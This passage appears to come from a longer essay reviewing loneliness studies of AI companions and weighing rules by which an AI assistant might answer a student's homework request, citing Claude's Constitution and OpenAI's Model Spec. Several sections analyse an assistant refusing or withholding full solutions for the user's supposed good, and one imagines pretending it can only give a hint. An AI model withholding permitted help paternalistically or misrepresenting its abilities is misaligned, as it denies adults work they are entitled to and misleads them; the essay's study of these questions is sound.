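There is also evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but people who texted a randomly chosen peer improved more. The comparison slightly favoured the peers, because participants had briefly met them in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier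 conversations.

The benefit of an AI companion depends on what the person would otherwise have done. A companion that helps as much as a stranger is an improvement for someone who would have watched videos alone, but it may leave someone who would have texted another student worse off.

The widow with no family or friends is the clearest case for an AI companion, but trials with older people have been small. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with 190 people in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the agents could reduce loneliness greatly, have no effect or make it worse. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more hopeful two-month study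 of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness and depression improved more in the group with the robot, and in interviews participants credited its company and a return to routine. A dog or a regular bus trip might also restore routine, though not everyone can manage either.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* rates the evidence for companion apps as weaker than that for chatbots that deliver structured therapy. So the argument for letting the widow have a companion is mostly that she has little to lose, which seems a good enough reason if she wants one.

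Some designers are trying to ease distress while encouraging human contact. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a student app with an AI coach that encourages users to act on their problems and connect with other people. Such an app could in principle preserve what is useful about loneliness, because the coach also prompts people to seek company.

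### A month of friendly conversation

Relief from loneliness after one evening with a chatbot may not last a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version and to either emotional or political topics.

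At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, partly because people got used to friendliness and partly because they came to find the cold versions more engaging. People felt less understood as the weeks went by, yet they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions. Those who had talked to a friendly version ended the month more interested in seeking AI company in future.

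Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking something and wanting it, as addiction research does. The two usually rise and fall together, but for 23% of participants wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a friendly chatbot instead of political ones with a cold chatbot, one more would show this pattern. A moderately friendly version, only a little friendlier than the typical model released in 2025, produced the strongest attachment.

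After four weeks, the friendly versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The estimate for social health was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10, which makes a large benefit or harm from friendliness unlikely over a month. People who talked about feelings ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who talked about politics.

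These results fit the worry that relief fades and has to be repeated, but they are weaker evidence about lonely people than they seem. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the public, and most participants probably had other company. A lonely person who chose to talk to an AI companion might benefit more, or become more attached to it. Everyone in the randomised comparison talked to a chatbot, so it measures the effect of friendliness but not the effect of the conversations themselves.

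### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. About half gave them up for two weeks, and the rest, the control group, for one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and few of their conversations were about relationships or feelings.

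Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Their working hours didn't change. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

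The effect is small, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. People knew which group they were in, and the bonus for complying was $80 for two weeks but less than $6 for one day. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had dropped out, against 14% of the others, though the result was similar after adjusting for this. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who spent more time on it each day didn't, which is a little surprising if that time was keeping them from other people.

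If the effect is real, it didn't come about in the way Zohar and colleagues feared. They expected AI companions to ease loneliness and so remove the reason to seek company, in which case people who lost their chatbot should have felt lonelier at first and then looked for others. But Zhao's participants mostly hadn't used ChatGPT for comfort. For some of them, it had removed a different reason to talk to someone, such as needing to know how long to roast a chicken.

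That kind of loss is easy to overlook because people don't ask a colleague for help in order to make a friend. Asking a person also takes more effort. Qi and Zhao (2026) compared questions to chatbots with questions on public forums in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, and found that people almost stopped hedging and being polite when they asked a chatbot. The student could still lose something by using an assistant that explains the algebra perfectly, if the alternative was an evening of doing the homework badly with two classmates.

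### Years of use

It isn't safe to extend these results to years of use, because Liu's experiments took about a quarter of an hour each, Kirk's trial took four weeks and the care robot study took two months. If the friendly chatbots in Kirk's trial had kept losing their advantage at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about six weeks. But it might equally have levelled off, as many people's satisfaction does after a change. Students might lose more skill each year or learn to use assistants better. Someone who feels comforted by an AI companion might stop accepting invitations within a year, or gain the confidence to accept more.

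*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to use it more for companionship. At the second survey, the more engaged users spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for how they had been doing a year earlier.

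The part of this link that ran through time with other people was tiny. By that route, engagement one standard deviation higher went with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it is also unclear which came first. People who were already spending less time with others might have turned to the app. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower wellbeing than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for the differences they knew about but couldn't correct for any others.

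A better study would randomize who is offered an AI companion, since researchers can't make people keep one for five years. It could offer free subscriptions to a third of a large group of lonely adults, places at a weekly dinner to another third, and nothing new to the rest. Every year, researchers would ask participants how lonely they were, whom they had seen that week, and whether they had anyone to call in an emergency. They could also ask friends and relatives, who might notice losses that participants no longer did. Pausing the app for a month would show whether its users had come to depend on it.

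The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found. If only half of those offered the app used it, the average difference between the groups would halve, and each group would need about 6,300 people. That is a lot for a university to recruit, but a company with millions of users could run the study, provided that outsiders analyzed the data.

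Even a study like that would miss some effects, because it changes things for scattered individuals while everyone around them carries on as before. Zhao's participants could ask their friends for help partly because those friends were still used to being asked. To see what happens when a whole community changes, researchers would have to assign assistants to some schools and not others, then test the students every year without letting them use AI. They could also count how often students asked one another for help once they all had an assistant that answered faster than their classmates did.

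## How an AI system could decide

The student's homework is due in the morning, so the assistant can't wait for the results of a five-year trial. It can write out the full solution, give hints or decline to help. It could choose by weighing different moral views, by penalising harm, by leaving the choice to the student, or by taking small steps it can undo.

### Weighing moral views

The assistant's designers may not know whether a good life depends on pleasure, on getting what one wants, or on a list of objective goods. They could give each view a credence, meaning how likely they think it is to be right, and have the assistant choose the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of an option *a* is

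p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + p₃V₃(a)

where each *p* is the credence in a view and each *V(a)* is how good the option is on that view. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Here is the student's case with invented ratings out of 10.

| | Hedonism (30%) | Desire theory (30%) | Objective list (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
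| Full solution | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Hints | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.0 |
| No help | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5.6 |

Giving hints comes out best even though only the desire theorist ranks it first. The hedonist prefers the full solution and the objective list theorist prefers to leave the student alone, but both rate hints almost as highly as their first choice. If the designers gave no credence to the desire theory, the assistant would decline to help when their credence in hedonism was below 25%, write out the solution when it was above about 71%, and give hints in between.

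The assistant also needs to know how much a point on one view's scale is worth on another's, and there is no agreed way to find out. If a point of pleasure mattered ten times as much as the designers assumed, the full solution would score higher than hints, 26.6 to 23.2. When there is no better way to compare the scales, MacAskill and his colleagues suggest adjusting them so that each view's values are equally spread out. This stops a view from having more influence just because its scale has bigger numbers, but it gives a view on which little is ever at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is.

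Views with infinite stakes cause even more trouble. An assistant that gave 1% credence to Ross's view that virtue outranks any amount of pleasure, and took it literally, would do whatever most improved the student's character, even if the other 99% of its credence went to views that supported something else.

### Penalising harm

A system that maximises expected value will accept more harm in exchange for an equal increase in benefit. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a rule for a system that is more reluctant than that. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

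E[Y | a] − λE[h | a; M]

Here *Y* is how well things turn out, *M* is a model of what causes what, and *h* is harm, which is how much better off the person would have been under some default action, such as the system doing nothing. Harm is zero if the person would have been no better off. λ sets how much extra weight harm gets, and at λ = 0 the system just maximises expected value.

Suppose 60% of students like this one would solve the problem alone and end the evening with a score of 8, while the other 40% would get stuck and end with a score of 2. With hints, everyone ends at 7, and with the full solution, everyone ends at 5. Compared with no help, hints lower the score of each student who would have solved the problem alone by 1 point, and the full solution lowers it by 3.

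| | Average result | Average harm | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Hints | 7.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| No help | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Once λ passes about 2.3, the assistant declines to help, although hints would do four students in ten a lot of good.

This differs from avoiding risk. Leaving students alone is the riskiest option here, since some end at 8 and others at 2, so a system that penalized variation would rate it lower. Richens and colleagues object that such a penalty can't distinguish losses the system caused from losses that would have happened anyway. Under their own rule, students who would have got stuck without the assistant don't count against it.

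The choice depends heavily on the default, meaning what would happen after a refusal. If the student would then get the solution from another chatbot, the realistic alternative to hints is a result of 5 for everyone. Compared with that, hints harm nobody, and they are the better choice however large λ is.

The rule also requires knowing what would have happened to the same student under a different choice, which nobody can observe. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out that even a perfect randomised experiment can only set limits on how often a choice causes harm. Suppose 60% of students pass a test after working alone and 70% pass after getting hints. The experiment would give these results whether hints helped one student in ten and harmed nobody, or caused three in ten to fail who would have passed alone and four in ten to pass who would have failed.

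The paper's other criticism is that ranking options by the harm they do can produce a cycle when there are more than two options. Suppose a school can choose between three tutors and has three equally common kinds of students.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of student | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second kind | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third kind | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching from tutor A to tutor B leaves two thirds of the students worse off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. A school that tried to harm as few students as possible could never settle on a tutor. Comparing every option with a single default avoids this cycle, but makes the choice of default even more important.

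*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* discusses an alternative called interventionist harm, which uses only the average results of each option, and an ordinary trial can measure these. But in the student's case, the average rises from 5.6 to 7 with hints, so this measure would miss the 60% of students who do slightly worse.

### Leaving it to the student

An assistant that defers to the student's informed choice needs to know the likely results of each option, but it doesn't need a theory of the good life. For this student, its predictions might be as follows.

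| | Correct answer tomorrow | Time tonight | Able to solve a similar problem alone next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 98% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Hints | 90% | 1 hour | 70% |
| No help | 60% | 3 hours | 65% |

A student who hopes to become a mathematician would probably choose hints. One with an early shift at a restaurant might choose the full solution, and could be right to. The assistant could present the choice to either of them without a table, by offering to write out the solution and mentioning that going through it together would be better preparation for the exam.

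The predictions may be wrong, and the assistant can influence the choice by how it describes the options. Most people in Luettgau's trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so an assistant that steered students toward hints could probably get most of them to choose hints. A choice steered this way is weak evidence of what the student wants. The rule also works badly for young children and for choices that put other people at risk.

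### Keeping options open

When the assistant is unsure what a student wants, it has a reason to start with a hint. It can still give the full solution afterwards, but a student who has read the solution can no longer work it out for themselves.

Suppose an AI assistant thinks a student is equally likely to want to learn the method or just to finish. For a student who wants to learn, hints are worth 9 and the full solution 3. For one who wants to finish, hints are worth 5 and the full solution 7. Giving the full solution straight away is worth 5 on average, and giving only hints is worth 7. If the assistant starts with a hint and then gives the solution to students who say they just want to finish, the delay lowers the value for those students from 7 to 6, but the overall average rises to 7.5.

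It is hard to know which steps are reversible. An assistant can later help a student it first refused, but it can't give back the evening the student lost. Small steps can also add up. If each full solution lowered a student's skill by 1%, one solution would matter little, but a hundred would remove 63% of that skill. An assistant that follows this rule therefore has to keep track of what it has done over a whole term.

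### Where the rules part

All four rules favour hints for a student who wants to learn, unless λ is very high. But another student may be taking algebra only because the degree requires it. This student wants the full solution and accepts that the exam will be harder without practice.

An assistant that defers to informed choices writes out the solution. An assistant that prefers reversible steps does too, because the student has already told it what it would have learned by giving a hint first. Under the harm penalty, the decision depends on whether losing a skill harms someone who doesn't want that skill.

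An assistant that weighs moral views may still refuse to give the full solution. Suppose the desire theorist now rates the full solution 9, hints 5 and no help 2. With the other ratings unchanged, hints win by 6.1 to 5.9, because the objective list theorist thinks the skill is good for the student even if the student doesn't want it. The rules differ on whether something can be good for a person who understands what it is and doesn't want it.

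The result also depends heavily on the credences. If the designers moved ten percentage points from the objective list to hedonism, the full solution would score higher, by 6.5 to 6.0. Deferring to the student seems better here, because it would be hard to justify overruling an adult on such a narrow and uncertain margin, and the student has to live with the outcome.

### Severe pain

Now suppose an AI system advises nurses on whether to give a patient with severe burns full pain relief, partial relief or none. A hedonist and a desire theorist might each rate these options 10, 2 and −10. We can keep the objective list theorist's ratings of 2, 7 and 8 from the homework case, to be as generous as possible to the idea that enduring hardship is good. Hardly any objective list theorists would accept those ratings for a burn, since most count pain as bad.

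With the same credences as before, full relief still scores highest at 6.8, compared with 4.0 for partial relief and −2.8 for no relief. No relief would score highest only if the designers were more than about 92% confident in this strange version of the objective list.

The harm penalty gives the same answer for almost any λ. Without treatment the patient stays in agony, so treatment does harm only through side effects. Suppose 2% of patients react badly and end up 20 points worse off than they would have been without treatment. The average of 6.8 already includes these patients. The average harm is then 0.4 and the average gain is 9.6, so the system would withhold treatment only if λ exceeded 24.

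Most patients would choose relief too, but asking is still worthwhile because some want to stay alert enough to talk to their families. Informed choice is hardest to apply when a person's wishes change with the pain. A woman may decide months before giving birth that she doesn't want an epidural, then ask for one during labour. She knows more about the pain now, but it may also stop her from thinking about anything else. Her midwife would normally respect the later request, unless they had agreed beforehand what to do if she changed her mind.

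The reasoning about reversible steps now favours acting quickly, because many painkillers wear off within hours and nobody can undo a night of agony. In the homework case, giving the solution was the irreversible step, since the student couldn't forget it after reading it. The four rules therefore agree much more firmly here than they did about the homework, and the answer no longer depends on the person's ambitions.

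### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Under it, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

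Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion.

They also warn that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. If Claude holds something back, it must say so. An assistant that could solve the problem but pretended it could only manage a hint would break that rule, even if the hint was better for the student.

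The considerations Askell and Carlsmith list for weighing harms resemble parts of the four rules. They include what difference Claude's action makes, whether the person consented, and how reversible the harm is. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions, though they assign no credences. They mostly rely on Claude's judgement to combine these. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls their unordered list of values solid but "not really an answer". That is a fair complaint if the goal is to predict what Claude will do, but a formula with made-up weights would not improve Claude's decisions, as the homework case shows.

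OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

According to the passages of the new text that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally, or tries to win immediate approval, isn't using its abilities where people most need them. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. So the model should consider how the user might respond to new information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point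 out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

This is close to deferring to informed choice. In the student's case, the AI would mention the exam, then write out the solution if the student still wanted it. Askell and Carlsmith give Claude slightly more room to act on what it infers about the person's interests, but in most homework cases the two documents would probably lead to the same reply.

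Mowshowitz thinks many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The student who has said nothing about wanting to learn is a hard case, because the assistant would have to guess whether the exam was worth mentioning.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, before the revision, asks models to favour reversible actions when they carry out tasks. It also says OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user. For teenagers, OpenAI also wants its models to put safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encourage offline relationships. A lonely fifteen-year-old would therefore get more encouragement to see other people than an adult who made the same request.

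Both companies say that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Changes to a whole society

If an assistant misjudges one consenting adult, that person can complain, change the settings or stop using it. If its default is wrong for a hundred million students, it repeats the mistake with all of them, and there may be no students without the assistant to compare them with. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be cautious about acting on its own partly because its errors can be repeated across many conversations.

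Informed choice is much harder to apply at this scale. A student can consent to losing some algebra practice, but can't consent on behalf of classmates who will no longer have anyone to work with. An AI system could add up everyone's predicted preferences and act on the total, but then a prediction would replace the vote, and people who disagreed would have no one to vote out of office.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to make such decisions. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it thought were good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. This is a good reason to keep the decision away from the model, but OpenAI still has a great deal of power when it chooses what the model does by default.

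Askell and Carlsmith suggest judging whether someone is using power legitimately by asking whether the process was fair, whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account, and whether they acted openly. Suppose a city wants to give every ten-year-old a tutor that offers hints but never solutions. An elected school board that debated the plan in public, with parents and teachers present, would do well on all three questions. If a company instead changed the tutor overnight without telling anyone, it would do badly, even if its choice was better for the children.

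Different bodies should make different decisions. A choir can set its own attendance rule and a school can decide how its pupils use AI for homework, but only a legislature should be able to ban human driving. AI systems can help by estimating a plan's effects or explaining each side's concerns. They can also help a school board test an AI tutor in a few schools first, so that the board can compare those schools with others and reverse the decision more easily.

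Even a fair vote shouldn't settle every question. Most voters don't have chronic pain, so they might easily believe that pain builds character. Their votes would be a poor reason to withhold treatment from people who have it.

AI companies have also asked the public directly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) describes a project in which the Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec where respondents' views differed from its policies. It rejected some of their proposals, including custom political content and erotica, as too risky.

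These projects give the companies better information about what people want. But each company chooses the questions and can reject the answers, so the projects don't make it accountable in the way an election would. They are more useful for setting defaults that users can change than for decisions that bind everyone.

### Letting communities define flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, proposes a way to give users and communities more of this power. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. Most work on AI alignment tries to stop systems from doing harm, but Laukkonen and colleagues want systems that also support human flourishing. They compare this to psychology, which studied mental illness for most of the twentieth century and only later studied what makes life go well.

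They don't want developers to decide what flourishing is. Some people would choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development or their religious ethics. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second kind consented guidance if the user has authorised it, and technocratic imposition if somebody else set the goals. For instance, the student could ask the assistant at the start of term to give only hints, and to remind them why if they complained. This resembles the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose.

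One proposal for communities is a layer of software between the basic model and the user. A professional body or a local group could write its values into this layer, and users could choose between competing versions. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum could set its own rules for the AI systems its members use. Assemblies of randomly selected people could help groups work out what they value, with the aim of clarifying disagreements rather than forcing everyone into one view.

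The proposal also suggests a better measure of success than a satisfaction rating. An assistant would do well if it helped someone finish a task and learn to do it alone next time. Measuring this for the student would require a test without the assistant.

This approach suits package deals well because communities disagree about which difficulties are worth keeping. A monastery and a chess club, for example, could each want an assistant to leave different things hard. Laukkonen and colleagues say a flourishing life may include struggle and sometimes suffering, so they aren't proposing to remove everything unpleasant.

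The plan relies on people being free to leave a community's system and use another. Adults with several good options can do that, but a child can't leave the homeschooling package a parent bought, and a teenager in a strict religious community may be able to leave only by losing their family. Communities therefore can't have complete control over what flourishing means for their members. Someone outside the community has to guarantee, for example, that a child learns to read.

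A market could also fail if people tend to prefer an assistant that agrees with them, as they did in Cheng's experiments, because the bestselling version of flourishing might then be the most flattering one. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest having independent auditors check whether a system supports the values it advertises. Audits would help prevent false advertising, but they would help less when customers knowingly buy flattery.

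They admit that their proposal isn't neutral, because it favours values that leave room for liberty and disagreement. They also leave open when an AI system may resist what a user wants now for the sake of the user's long-term flourishing. The assistant has to decide this when the student asks for the solution.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold help?

If an adult student understands the options and asks for the solution to an algebra problem, an assistant that refuses because struggling would be good for the student's character is treating the student like a child. The student didn't ask for help with their character. A company that could refuse for this reason could justify refusing almost anything, since nearly every kind of help makes something easier.

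The objection is much weaker if the student asked for hints at the start of term, or if a teacher set that rule for a course the student chose to take. It is also weaker if the assistant offers a hint first and gives the full solution on request. Offering a hint first steers the student a little, but so does giving the solution at once, because some students would have wanted to try the problem first and can't after reading the answer.

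With the earlier numbers, when the assistant starts with a hint, a student who just wants to finish loses 1 point and a student who wants to learn gains 6. Starting with a hint is worth doing if more than one student in seven wants to learn, which is probably the case in an app for schools but not in a tool for engineers. Engineers would quickly get frustrated with an assistant that offered a hint every time they asked for a bending load. Users should be able to turn hints off once instead of asking for the solution each time.

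### Does caution protect existing hardship?

Two of the rules can favour leaving people with the hardships they already have. Under the harm penalty, an assistant with a high λ leaves four students in ten stuck, because it counts the harm it might do but not the harm it fails to prevent. An AI system that takes only small steps may leave people lonely for years while it checks that helping them is safe. The reversal test was designed to detect this kind of bias towards the status quo.

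The decision should take into account what people lose by waiting. Suppose a new treatment for chronic pain is ready, and doctors think there is a 95% chance that it works and a 5% chance that it does as much harm each year as it would do good if it worked. In a year they will know which. If they wait, each patient gives up an expected 0.95 years of relief. If they start now, each patient has a 5% chance of being harmed, for however long the harm lasts.

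If the harm ends when the doctors stop the treatment, the expected harm from starting now is only about 0.05 years, and waiting would be a bad mistake. If the harm could last for forty years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 40, or 2 years, and waiting is better. The two options are equal when the harm would last 19 years. Caution is therefore justified when a mistake would be hard to undo, but not merely because a hardship already exists.

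The same calculation applies to AI companions, though the probabilities are much harder to estimate. There is little reason to make a lonely person wait if they could stop using a companion after a bad month and be no worse off, but if a few years of use could leave a teenager unable to make friends, there is much more reason to wait and find out how likely that is.
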